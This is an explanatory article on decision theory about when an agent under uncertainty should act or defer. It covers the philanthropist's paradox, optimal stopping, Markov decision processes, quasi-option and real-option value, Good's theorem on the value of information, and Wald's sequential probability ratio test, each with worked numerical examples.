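# When a Rational Agent Under Uncertainty Keeps Accumulating Options Instead of Acting

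## What deferral is and how to describe it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and what it wants. The agent may be a person, a foundation, a government or a computer program. Most textbook problems are about which option the agent should take, but others are about when it should act. Often it should wait, because an agent that is unsure of the facts, or of its own goals, can gain by learning more or gathering resources before it commits itself. But the reason for waiting today may hold just as well tomorrow and every day after that. If it does, each decision to wait is reasonable on its own, but the agent never does what it was waiting to do.

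*The philanthropist's paradox*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the plainest case of deferral. It describes a donor who values future happiness as much as present happiness. Invested money doubles about every fifty years, so a gift made in two hundred years does sixteen times as much good as a gift today. But the trustees can repeat the argument in two hundred years, and if they keep investing, the fund never does any good. Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, raised the same worry about famine relief. Moller thought the delay would probably end, because easily preventable deaths may largely disappear within a few centuries and because nobody can trust a will to work as intended a thousand years on. But Moller conceded that the argument might in principle imply indefinite delay.

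Economists met the problem earlier, in the 1960s, when Tjalling Koopmans studied a planner who gives everyone's welfare equal weight, regardless of when they live, in a society whose population grows exponentially. Shiell (2005) explains in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* that such a planner has reason to save up for a burst of consumption, and that a later burst always reaches more people than an earlier one. The planner therefore always postpones it and in the limit saves everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

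### Expected utility, irreversibility and discounting

A utility is a number that represents how good the agent considers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holiday destinations. Someone rates Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. On the orthodox theory, a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

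Suppose an agent has a fund that it can spend only once, on project A or project B. The right project yields a utility of 1 and the wrong one yields 0, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be right. Spending the fund now on either project has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The agent can't get the money back, so spending it is the agent's *terminal action*, the irreversible act it was preparing for.

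Because spending the fund is irreversible, the agent will still have a choice tomorrow only if it waits today. Irreversibility alone does not make waiting prudent, however. If nothing changes overnight, the fund will still be worth 0.5 tomorrow, and the agent will have gained nothing by keeping its choice open.

It may even have lost something. Benefits at different times are usually compared using a *discount factor*, γ. This is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a benefit one step later relative to the same benefit now, so a benefit n steps away gets the weight γⁿ. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a smaller γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards; engineers commonly choose a value close to 1. With γ = 0.99, spending the fund tomorrow is worth 0.495 today.

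Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting when other people's welfare is at stake. A less controversial reason to discount is that the agent may lose the opportunity to act. Let h be the *hazard*, the chance per step that this happens, through theft, war, a change in the law or the agent's own destruction. Even an agent that doesn't care when a benefit arrives must multiply a benefit n steps away by (1 − h)ⁿ, the chance that it will still be able to bring the benefit about. A hazard of 1% therefore has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99.

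Constant discounting also keeps an agent's plans stable, because the passing of time alone never reverses its preferences. In an example from *Procrastination Talk* (2014), someone who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26. Discounting also limits how long an agent can sensibly plan to wait. The fund can never yield more than 1, so a plan that is certain to wait n steps is worth at most γⁿ. At γ = 0.99 this bound drops below 0.5 at the 69th step, so a plan that is certain to wait that long cannot beat spending today. At γ = 1 there is no such limit.

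### Stopping rules and the meaning of "indefinite"

Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to act. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes an agent that observes a series of random quantities, one at a time. After each observation, the agent may stop and collect a payoff that depends on what it has seen, or it may continue. A *stopping rule* determines whether the agent acts now or keeps waiting, based only on what it has seen so far.

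Selling a house is the standard example. Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, seeing each new offer costs the seller 0.02, and the seller can go back to an earlier offer. The best rule is to keep looking until an offer reaches 0.8. If the best offer so far is 0.8, the next one has a one-in-five chance of being better, and a better offer is 0.1 higher on average. The expected gain from looking again is therefore 0.02, which just covers the cost.

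*Deferral* means not taking the terminal action now although it is available. The seller who turns down 0.7 is deferring. *Indefinite deferral* is a policy under which there is a positive probability that the terminal action never happens or, in the notation of stopping theory, that the stopping time N is infinite. Every stopping problem must specify the payoff from never stopping, which is minus infinity for the house seller, who would keep paying for offers forever, and 0 for the holder of the fund.

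The house seller does not do that. The house will sell with probability 1, although there is no date by which it is certain to have sold. The chance of having no acceptable offer shrinks towards zero over time, and after 30 days it is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800.

A coin-tossing problem from the same text shows how much the two ideas can differ. A player tosses a fair coin, may stop at any time, and receives the proportion of heads so far. Playing for ever yields ½, because the proportion converges to ½. One simple rule is to stop as soon as heads outnumber tails, which yields π/4 (about 0.785) on average, only a little less than the best known rules. Heads will eventually outnumber tails with probability 1, so the rule does not defer indefinitely. But the average number of tosses before this happens is infinite, so the guarantee of stopping can be of little use to someone who cares how long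 it takes.

The opposite case is also possible. Suppose the holder of the fund adopts the rule "spend only when certain which project is right". Decisive evidence usually turns up within a week, but there is a 10% chance that no such evidence exists. Most agents with this rule act promptly, but the rule still leads to indefinite deferral with a probability of 10%.

The definition does not imply that indefinite deferral is a mistake. In the coin game, continuing forever is better than stopping with fewer heads than tails. But in the fund example, never spending is the worst policy, yielding 0 compared with 0.5 for spending at random.

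### The fund as a Markov decision process

In a stopping problem, the agent decides only whether to stop. The *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is more general and is the standard model in research on AI agents. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and rewards, usually with a discount factor. The future depends only on the present state and the actions taken, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

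A *policy* specifies the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The *value function* of a policy gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows that policy. The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy achieves from it. It satisfies a recursive rule called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, for whichever action makes this sum largest.

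In its basic form the fund needs only two states, "unspent" and "spent". Spending brings an expected reward of 0.5 and ends the matter. Waiting brings no reward and leaves the agent where it was. If V is the optimal value of holding the unspent fund, then

V = max{0.5, γV}.

With γ = 0.99, the solution is V = 0.5. Waiting one step is worth 0.495, so the agent should spend at once. With γ = 1, the optimal value is still 0.5, but waiting one step is also worth 0.5, so spending and waiting are tied. If the agent waits, it faces the same tie at the next step. If it always waits, it ends up with 0, even though it never picked an option with a lower value than the alternative.

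The agent assigns the wrong value to waiting. Holding the fund is worth 0.5 only if the agent eventually spends it, and an agent that always waits never spends it. This is the simplest version of the philanthropist's problem. If the fund also grows a little with each step, the tie becomes a strict preference for waiting.

### Waiting, learning and accumulating

An outsider sees that the agent has an unspent fund, which is consistent with at least three activities. To tell them apart, the description of the state must also include the size of the fund and the agent's probability that A is the right project.

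An agent that is merely waiting changes neither the probability of a payoff nor its size. It may be hoping for an outside event, such as a good offer on a house. An agent that is learning changes the probability, and if evidence raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, spending on A is worth 0.8. An agent that is accumulating changes the size of the payoff. If the fund grows by 60% and the yield grows in proportion, spending on A is again worth 0.8, though the agent knows no more than it did at the start.

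Although the figures are equal, learning and accumulation differ in a way that affects whether the delay ends. Learning can raise the value of the original fund to at most 1, because an agent that is certain has nothing left to find out about the choice, whereas accumulation has no built-in limit. The lack of a limit also poses some difficulty for the theory itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among the four major challenges to expected utility.

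*Optimal Stopping and Applications* has a clear example of each. In a Bayes sequential decision problem, a statistician pays for observations one by one before choosing an action, and only learns in the meantime. In the burglar problem, a burglar adds to a fortune with each burglary but loses everything if caught, and already knows the odds. Suppose the average haul is 1 and the chance of capture is 10%. With a fortune of x, one more burglary leaves the burglar with 0.9 × (x + 1) on average, which is more than x only while x is below 9, so the burglar should retire once the fortune reaches 9. Accumulation ends because capture would take the whole fortune, while the average haul stays the same size. The answer would be different if the hauls grew in proportion to the fortune.

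Real agents mix learning and accumulating. For example, a foundation might employ researchers while its endowment grows, and you can't tell from its accounts whether it is holding on to its money to learn more first or to have more to spend later.

### Ordinary procrastination

People also put things off because something else seems more pressing today and tomorrow seems a better time, a reason unrelated to information or growth. *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) gives the classic account. Akerlof had a package to post and put it off every morning for this reason. It left some months later, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

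*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) expresses the story as a formula. Posting the package takes a one-time effort c, and each day of delay brings a loss of x. The sender has *present bias*, which makes effort and losses that fall today seem larger than they are, by a factor b greater than 1. Posting today therefore feels like bc, and posting tomorrow feels like c + x, so the sender waits whenever (b − 1)c > x. With c = 10, x = 1 and b = 1.2, the exaggeration is 2 and the loss from a day's delay is 1, so the sender waits, and repeats the same calculation each day until the deadline. If the deadline is day 30, the sender has by then lost 29 through delay and still has to make the effort of 10. A sender without the bias has b = 1 and posts the package on the first day.

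Unlike the philanthropist, this agent doesn't stick to its plans. Today it sincerely intends to post the package tomorrow, but tomorrow it changes its mind, although nothing about the task has changed. *Procrastination and Impatience* notes that some economists reserve "procrastination" for unplanned postponement caused by false beliefs, and use "delay" when the agent correctly foresees its own behaviour. *Read This Paper Later* adds that a fully rational model produces serious procrastination only if the agent is extremely impatient, and cannot explain why people procrastinate against their own wishes.

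The length of a delay is a poor guide to the harm it does. In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016) consider a student whose homework takes twice as much effort each day it is put off. Each day, the student has a 1/3 chance of weighing effort accurately and a 2/3 chance of counting that day's effort as three times what it is. The student does the work on the first day without this bias, which on average is the third day. Yet the expected effort grows exponentially with the time to the deadline, because the effort required doubles daily while the chance that the student still hasn't done the work falls by only a third.

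Deadlines do not reliably tell the two kinds of delay apart, because they can also help an agent that is not procrastinating in Akerlof's sense. A deadline helps the biased agent, and Kleinberg and Oren point out that an agent with consistent preferences can never gain from having fewer choices. But in their model every task has a last step, and so an optimal way to complete it. The fund with γ = 1 has no last step. An agent with no present bias that always settles the tie by waiting gets 0 if it can wait forever and 0.5 with a deadline.

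An agent without present bias may still put off an irreversible act because keeping the choice open is itself valuable (*option value*), because more information is coming, because its resources are growing, or because it trusts its later self to choose better. An AI agent may also wait because open options are useful for many different goals, which a measure called POWER is meant to quantify, or because it is uncertain which goal it should serve.

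## Option value and irreversible acts

So far the agent has had nothing to gain from waiting, because it would learn nothing new by tomorrow. Now suppose that a trial ends tomorrow and will show for certain whether A or B is the right project. Spending today is still worth 0.5. If the agent waits, it will spend the fund on the right project and get 1, one step later, so waiting is worth γ. With γ = 0.99 the agent should wait, even though spending today has a positive expected value. The option to wait adds γ − 0.5 to the value of the fund whenever γ exceeds 0.5.

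The agent has a reason to wait only because spending is irreversible and the trial result is still to come, and both conditions are needed. If it could take its money back, it would spend on A today and move the money to B tomorrow if the trial showed that B was better.

### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher made this argument about the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did the economist Claude Henry the same year. Cost–benefit analysts commonly replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and recommended development if the total favored it. That method assumes the owner must decide the land's future today, so it undervalues leaving the land alone.

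Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, set the argument out in two periods. The owner can develop now, develop later or never develop, and cannot undo development. Let B₂(0) be the second-period benefit of wild land and B₂(1) that of developed land. Both are uncertain today, but the owner will learn them at the start of the second period. An owner who has kept the land wild will then choose the better use, and can expect E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}], where E stands for the average over everything the owner might learn. An owner who has to choose without the news can only pick the use with the higher average. The difference is the *quasi-option value*:

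E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}.

Option value cannot be negative, because choosing after learning the facts is on average at least as good as choosing without them. It is zero if the same use is best whatever the owner learns. It does not depend on dislike of risk, so an owner who cares only about average returns has the same reason to wait. In this model, the prospect of learning more can turn a decision to develop now into a decision to wait, but never the reverse.

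In the fund example, waiting for the news is worth γ and waiting without it is worth 0.5γ, so the quasi-option value is 0.5γ. This is the value of the news to an agent that has already decided to wait, so a large quasi-option value does not prove that the agent should wait. Suppose the trial takes so long that γ, the discount factor for the whole wait, is only 0.4. The quasi-option value is then 0.2, but waiting yields 0.4 and spending today yields 0.5. The agent should therefore spend today, and the news is worth nothing to it because it will arrive too late to affect anything. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished the option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

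Albers, Fisher and Hanemann estimated the size of the correction for Khao Yai National Park in central Thailand, in a study described by Mäler and Fisher. They divided the area into four plots and planned their use over three twelve-year periods. They could preserve a plot, open it to small-scale farming and gathering, or turn it irreversibly into permanent farmland and eucalyptus plantations. The main uncertainty was whether the park would keep its elephants and grow in value, or lose much of its tourism. The best plan developed one of the inner plots and halved the local parkland when the planners ignored future information, but preserved that plot when they took it into account. The option value was only 1.6% of the total value of the land. An amount that small can change the decision only where the competing uses are nearly equal in value, as they evidently were on that plot. Mäler and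 Fisher think the figure is probably too low, because the possible outcomes for tropical forests differ more widely than the study assumed.

### Acts that are only partly irreversible

Few acts are completely irreversible. Suppose that after a wrong choice the agent can recover a fraction f of the fund and spend it on the other project. Spending today is then worth 0.5 + 0.5γf, and waiting is better as long as f is below 2 − 1/γ. At γ = 0.99 this limit is about 99%, so the agent should wait for the trial unless it could recover almost everything. At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 89%. Mäler and Fisher show that an agent unsure whether it will be able to reverse its act should do less than if it were sure it could, and less still as the chance of irreversibility rises.

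The conclusion is weaker when the agent chooses how much to do, not just whether to act. If a developer can restore land at a fixed cost per hectare, the prospect of better information may either raise or lower the best amount to develop at first. Mäler and Fisher suggest that this may be why uncertainty about climate change has led some economists to favour deeper cuts in emissions now and others shallower ones. If the restoration cost per hectare instead starts low and rises with the amount restored, the prospect of better information again favours developing less at first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but it fails when the decision maker is very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

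### How good must the prospects be?

In the fund example, all the news arrives at once, and after that the agent has no reason to wait. But often news keeps arriving for as long as the agent watches, and the agent then needs a rule for how good the prospects must be before it acts.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) derives such a rule. In one of its examples, a government plans to build a canal through the Everglades, a wetland national park in Florida. The government can build at any time for a fixed cost I, but cannot undo the project. V is the present value of the benefits from building immediately. The government knows today's V but not its future values. V grows at an average rate of α per year and fluctuates randomly with volatility σ. The government discounts the future at a rate ρ, which is higher than α, so waiting reduces the expected discounted value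 of the benefits at a rate δ = ρ − α.

The best policy is to invest the first time V reaches some fixed level C. If V is still below C, this policy is worth

(C − I) × (V/C)^β.

The first factor is the net gain at the moment of investing. The second shrinks that gain to allow for the time V may take to reach C, and for the chance that it never does. Raising C increases the gain and postpones it. The best compromise is

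C = βI/(β − 1), where β = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2ρ/σ²].

Take ρ = 4% and σ = 20%. If V has no tendency to grow, so that δ is also 4%, then β = 2 and the agent should wait until V reaches 2I, twice the cost of investing. At V = 1.5I, it would gain 0.5I by investing at once, but holding out for 2I is worth 0.56I. Even at V = I, where investing at once gains nothing, the opportunity is worth 0.25I. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this kind of analysis standard in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, and economists now call such opportunities *real options*.

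The policy can also defer indefinitely in the sense defined earlier. McDonald and Siegel note that V may never reach the threshold when growth is slow relative to volatility (α below σ²/2). With the figures above, an agent that starts at V = I has only a 50% chance of ever investing. V does not grow on average, so if it doubles half the time, it must fall towards zero the other half. Never investing is not a failure of the policy in those cases, because the project eventually becomes almost worthless.

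If V instead grows by 3% a year, δ is 1% and the threshold rises to about 6.4I. V is then certain to reach the threshold, but starting from I it takes 185 years on average.

### Why the threshold becomes infinite

As δ approaches 0, β approaches 1 and the threshold rises without limit. Robert Merton's 1973 work on financial options explains why. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. Merton showed that if the share pays no dividend, the holder should never exercise the option before that date.

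Suppose the fixed price is 100, the share stands at 150 and pays no dividend, and the bank pays 4% interest. A holder who exercises today gets the share for 100. If the holder instead leaves the 100 in the bank for a year and then exercises, they get the same share and keep 4 in interest. If the share has fallen below 100 by then, they can let the option lapse and keep the money. Waiting is therefore always at least as good as exercising today. A dividend changes the calculation, because only someone who owns the share receives it.

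McDonald and Siegel point out that their investment opportunity is a call option on a share, where V is the share price, I is the fixed price at which the holder can buy the share, and δ is the dividend. An ordinary call option expires, so its holder eventually has to decide whether to buy. Their option never expires, and at δ = 0 the agent never invests. A trader can still profit by selling the option, but a philanthropist who wants the hospital built gains nothing until someone builds it.

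This difficulty remains in the formula when δ = 0. A policy of investing when V reaches C is then worth V(1 − I/C). Starting from V = I, a threshold of 2I yields 0.5I, one of 10I yields 0.9I and one of 100I yields 0.99I. A higher threshold always yields more, but never investing yields nothing, so there is no best time to invest.

As δ goes to 0, the threshold becomes infinite with or without uncertainty. If V grows steadily and σ is zero, the agent has nothing to learn, but the best threshold is still ρI/δ. At δ = 1% that is 4I, so most of the rise from I to 6.4I comes from growth. At δ = 4% the threshold without volatility is I, so the whole rise to 2I comes from uncertainty.

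*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the same as quasi-option value, and that postponing has value only if the decision maker learns by waiting. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) rejected this and divided Dixit and Pindyck's value into the value of the information and the value of postponement itself. In the fund example, the information is worth 0.5γ and postponement is worth 0.5γ − 0.5. At γ = 0.99 these are 0.495 and −0.005, which add up to the 0.49 the agent gains from being able to wait.

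The case without volatility shows that Mensink and Requate are right, and the division between information value and postponement value affects whether deferral ends. In the fund example, the information part disappears once the trial is over, but the postponement part does not depend on news. If the fund grew fast enough to outweigh discounting, postponement would have a positive value every day, however much the agent already knew.

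The threshold comes back down if the agent might lose the opportunity while waiting. McDonald and Siegel consider the possibility that V suddenly falls to zero and the opportunity disappears. This risk, or hazard, has the same effect on the threshold as adding its yearly probability to the discount rate. With ρ and α both at 4%, a hazard of 1% a year reduces the threshold from infinity to about 7.3I. The wait is still long enough that an agent starting at V = I has slightly less than an even chance of investing before it loses the opportunity.

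### The bad news principle

More volatility makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, but only the bad ones give the agent a reason to wait. Ben Bernanke called this the *bad news principle* in a 1983 paper on business cycles.

Dixit and Pindyck's book illustrates the principle with a two-period model that Mäler and Fisher also use. A firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs 88, interest is 10% and widgets sell for 10 this year. From next year on, the price will be either 15 or 5 forever, with equal probability. If the firm builds now, its expected revenue has a present value of 110, so its expected profit is 22. If it waits a year, it will build only if the price goes up. It would then make a profit of 77, which is worth 35 today after allowing for the one-in-two chance and a year's interest. Waiting is therefore better by 13.

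Waiting's advantage of 13 has three components: the firm gives up this year's revenue of 10, saves 8 by paying for the factory a year later, and avoids a loss of 33 if the price falls, which is worth 15 today. The high price doesn't affect this advantage because the firm will own the factory under either plan if the price rises. If the high price were 30 instead of 15, building now would be worth 97 and waiting 110, and the difference would still be 13. If the low price were 3 instead of 5, the advantage of waiting would rise to 23.

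The value of waiting depends on both the probability and the severity of bad news. Bernanke used this "bad news principle" to explain why investment can slump after an event whose long-run consequences are unclear. Firms that expect to know more soon have a reason to wait, even if they are no more pessimistic on average.

News is bad in this sense if it would make the agent regret having acted, even if it is good for the world. Mäler and Fisher describe Jon Conrad's 1997 study of the Headwaters Forest, a large stand of old redwoods in northern California. Felling it would have brought in about $550 million. The standing forest provides recreation, wildlife habitat and flood control, and Conrad estimated from visits to a nearby national park that the value of these services grew by about 5% a year, with a volatility of 10%. At a discount rate of 6%, felling was worthwhile only if the services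 were worth less than $5.0 million a year. With a volatility of 20%, the threshold fell to $4.0 million, because there was a greater chance that their value would rise enough to make the owner regret felling the forest.

At a discount rate of 5% or less, felling is never optimal in Conrad's model. The agent puts off the irreversible act forever but receives the benefits of the forest every year. *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2014) has a similar result for a fishery in which errors in measuring the stock and in controlling the catch can combine to drive the fish to extinction. The planner is so patient that it gives no weight to any finite stretch of time. If some policy avoids extinction and still provides a positive average benefit, no policy that leads to extinction within a finite time is optimal. Such a planner can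 preserve the stock indefinitely because people eat fish in the meantime, whereas the fund provides nothing until the agent spends it.

### Uncertainty about future preferences

An agent may know the facts and still be unsure what it will want. In one respect, this uncertainty is no different from uncertainty about the facts. If the holder of the fund will find out tomorrow whether it prefers A or B, and today considers each equally likely, waiting is worth γ and spending now is worth 0.5, as before.

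But the chance that an agent's preferences will change gives waiting an option value only if the agent has a reason to respect the later preference, such as regarding the change as a discovery. Suppose the agent prefers project A today and sees a 30% chance that it will prefer project B tomorrow. Judged by its present preference, spending on A now is worth 1, but waiting is worth only 0.7γ, because the agent would spend the money on the wrong project if it changed its mind.

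Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, assume that today's planners respect the preferences of later generations. The planners divide a fixed stock of a resource such as oil over time. At an unknown date, people's tastes change, and the utility of any given amount of consumption either rises to 1 + a times its old level, with probability q, or falls to 1 − b times that level. If the possible rise and fall balance out, so that q(1 + a) + (1 − q)(1 − b) = 1, the best plan is the same as if tastes were certain never to change, so the planners save no extra oil in case later people value it more.

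The quasi-option formula explains this. Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the best way to divide the remaining oil over time, so the planners' successors will use what is left in the same way whatever the planners learn about tastes. Since this information cannot change any choice, it gives no reason to keep the choice open. The planners should save more only if they expect oil to be valued more highly on average, and that would be a reason to save even if the rise were certain.

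The result is different for a resource that people also value when they leave it alone, such as a forest. How much a later generation cares about standing trees will affect how many it keeps, so learning its tastes is useful. Yet uncertainty does not always favour conservation. Beltratti and colleagues find that the stock people should keep until tastes settle can be larger or smaller than if tastes were certain to stay the same, and that it is smaller if a rise in the forest's value is unlikely enough. An argument for waiting therefore has to say how likely each change in tastes is and what our descendants would do differently, as well as that their tastes may change.

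### When waiting closes options

McDonald and Siegel begin with an asymmetry between building the canal, which a government cannot undo, and deferring, which leaves it free to build later. Many decisions lack this asymmetry. Suppose project A will close unless it is funded today. An agent that waits will learn which project is right, but if it is A, the agent will be too late to fund it. Waiting is then worth 0.5γ, less than the 0.5 the agent would get by spending at once. More generally, if the right project will have closed by tomorrow with probability k, waiting is worth γ(1 − k). At γ = 0.99, the agent should wait only if k is below about 49%.

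Cutting carbon dioxide emissions and failing to cut them each close some options. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that, by a calculation Mäler and Fisher cite, a few more decades of unrestrained emissions would leave concentrations at more than twice today's level a thousand years later. But money spent on specialised equipment is also hard to recover. The OECD notes in its discussion of quasi-option value that both the benefits a policy gives up and the costs it incurs can be irreversible, and gives investment in fishing fleets as an example of an irreversible cost. Option value is a reason to choose whichever course keeps the more valuable choices open, which need not be the one that involves doing less.

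Opportunities can also expire. If the investment opportunity in McDonald and Siegel's model has a last day, an agent that still holds it on that day should invest if V exceeds I by any amount, because it can no longer wait. Other opportunities fade without a fixed end date, as when a firm knows that rivals will copy its new product and reduce its profits. With a discount rate of 2% and a volatility of about 14%, the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost if V has no tendency to rise or fall. If V tends to fall by 5% a year, the firm should invest once the benefits are about 1.2 times the cost. At 25% a year the threshold is 1.04 times the cost, so an agent whose opportunity is fading that quickly should act on almost any positive net benefit.

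An agent can learn some facts only by acting. Suppose no trial is under way, and the only way to find out whether A works is to spend a tenth of the fund on it. An agent that waits learns nothing. If it spends the tenth on A today, it gets an expected 0.05 from that and can put the other nine tenths into the right project tomorrow. The total is 0.94, compared with 0.5 for committing the whole fund at once. In this case, an agent that wants to keep its main choice open until it knows more has to spend some of the fund first.

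Acting first can also reduce how much an agent has to think through. In *Thinking Ahead* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2005), an investor must choose a further action after investing, and the right one depends on which situation then arises. Working out the right action for any situation takes time. The investment is worthwhile in every situation, so delaying it has no option value. If there are only a few possible situations, the investor may still do better to think some of them through before investing, so that it can respond faster later. If there are a great many, it should invest at once and think afterwards, when it has only one situation to consider.

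## The value of information and when to stop learning

An investor who works out what to do in each situation before investing spends time getting information. How long this is worth doing depends on the *value of information*, the rise in expected utility from learning something before choosing. Suppose the holder of the fund can read a report that names the right project 80% of the time. Following the report raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so the report is worth 0.3. Perfect information would be worth 0.5, and no source of information about the two projects can be worth more.

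### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. Suppose the agent can choose an act now, or first learn the answer to some question and then choose. Let P(k) be the probability of answer k, and EU(a | k) the expected utility of act a if the answer is k. An agent that chooses now must pick the same act whatever the answer, so it can expect

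max over a of Σ P(k) EU(a | k).

An agent that learns first can pick a different act for each answer, and expects

Σ P(k) max over a of EU(a | k).

The second quantity is at least as large as the first. Let a* be the act the agent would choose now. After any answer k the agent can still choose a*, so the best act given k is at least as good as a* given k. This holds for every answer, so it holds on average. Learning is strictly better if some answer with positive probability would make the agent prefer another act to a*.

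London and Mohseni (2025) note in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the proof requires the information to be costless and the agent's choices not to affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The agent must also expect its later self to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. The paper also extends the theorem to learning about one's own values.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds cases in which a rational agent would refuse free information. In one, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first read a summary that reveals the novel's villain. The reader prefers the novel for its suspense, which the summary would spoil. Good's proof assumes that learning doesn't change how good each act is, but here it makes reading the novel worse. One could reply that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading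 an unspoiled one, but then learning removes an option, which the proof also rules out.

In another case, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window before choosing, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it takes the black box, because the act of looking makes it confident that she predicted this, even though the weather outside is irrelevant to the boxes. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, looking is worth only $0.50 when judged beforehand.

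Cases like these are rare in the laboratory or the market. A foundation does not change which project works by reading a trial report, so the theorem holds for most agents putting off a decision, as long as the information is free.

### Free information gives no reason to stop

Suppose that a new report on the two projects arrives every day. Each report is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent neither pays for reports nor discounts the future. If it follows the majority of the reports, it chooses the right project with probability 0.8 after one report, 0.90 after three and 0.94 after five. The probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, so whatever day the agent picks, a later day would be better. If it keeps waiting for this reason, it never spends the fund and gets 0.

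Good's theorem compares choosing now with learning something and then choosing. Both plans end in a choice, so the theorem does not show that an agent should keep learning forever. An agent can apply the theorem any finite number of times and still have a plan that ends in a choice, but if it applies the theorem endlessly, it never chooses. The same difficulty arose for the canal with δ = 0.

### What a cost per look does

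Now suppose that each report lowers the agent's utility by c. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proved a general limit on how much such an agent will look. The paper is about computation. A program that plays Go, for example, can simulate how the game might continue after each candidate move, but every simulation takes time, and the program eventually has to move. Like a report, a simulation is a look, because it uses up something of value and may change the choice.

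The limit follows from comparing the best policy with choosing at once. Looking can improve the final choice by at most the value of perfect information. The average bill for looking is c times the expected number of looks, E[N]. If the bill exceeded the improvement, the agent would do better to choose at once, so under an optimal policy

E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c.

For the fund, the value of perfect information is 0.5, so the agent looks at most 50 times on average at c = 0.01 and at most 500 times at c = 0.001. This limit holds however good or bad the reports are, because the argument assumes nothing about them. A policy with any positive probability of looking forever would have an infinite average cost, so an optimal policy stops with probability 1. Any fixed cost per look, however small, therefore rules out deferring action forever to gather information. An outsider who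 knows the stakes and the cost can also compare the agent's behaviour with the limit.

Discounting has the same effect here even if the reports are free. The agent can always get at least 0.5 by spending the fund today, so at γ = 0.99 it loses at least 0.005 for each day it waits. By the same reasoning, it waits at most 100 days on average. This limit does not hold for the canal, where the gain from acting at once can fall to zero, and the agent then loses nothing by waiting. It also does not hold if the stakes grow while the agent looks, because the value of perfect information then has no fixed ceiling.

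### Wald's test

The limit of 50 looks applies to every kind of report, so most agents should stop much sooner. To decide when, the agent needs a rule that weighs the evidence so far against the drawbacks of gathering more. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, considered the case of two hypotheses. After each observation in his *sequential probability ratio test*, the statistician divides the probability of all the data so far under the first hypothesis by their probability under the second. The statistician accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts the second if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps sampling.

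In the fund example, each report multiplies the odds by four in favour of the project it names. Two reports that disagree cancel out, so the odds depend only on how many more reports favour one project than the other. The test then amounts to waiting until one project leads by a set number of reports. The table below gives the results for four possible leads at a cost of 0.01 per report, without discounting.

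| Lead required | Chance of choosing the right project | Average number of reports | Expected utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.0 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.9 | 0.912 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.8 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 6.6 | 0.930 |

The agent should spend the fund as soon as one project leads by three, which takes about five reports on average, a tenth of what the general limit allows. If each report costs a tenth as much, 0.001, the best lead rises to five, but the average number of reports less than doubles, to 8.3, because the agent is already almost certain of the answer at a lead of three.

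Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The saving can be large. An agent that fixed the number of reports in advance and followed the majority would need 11 to be as reliable as the agent that waits for a lead of three. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) characterised the best rule for sequential choices among several actions.

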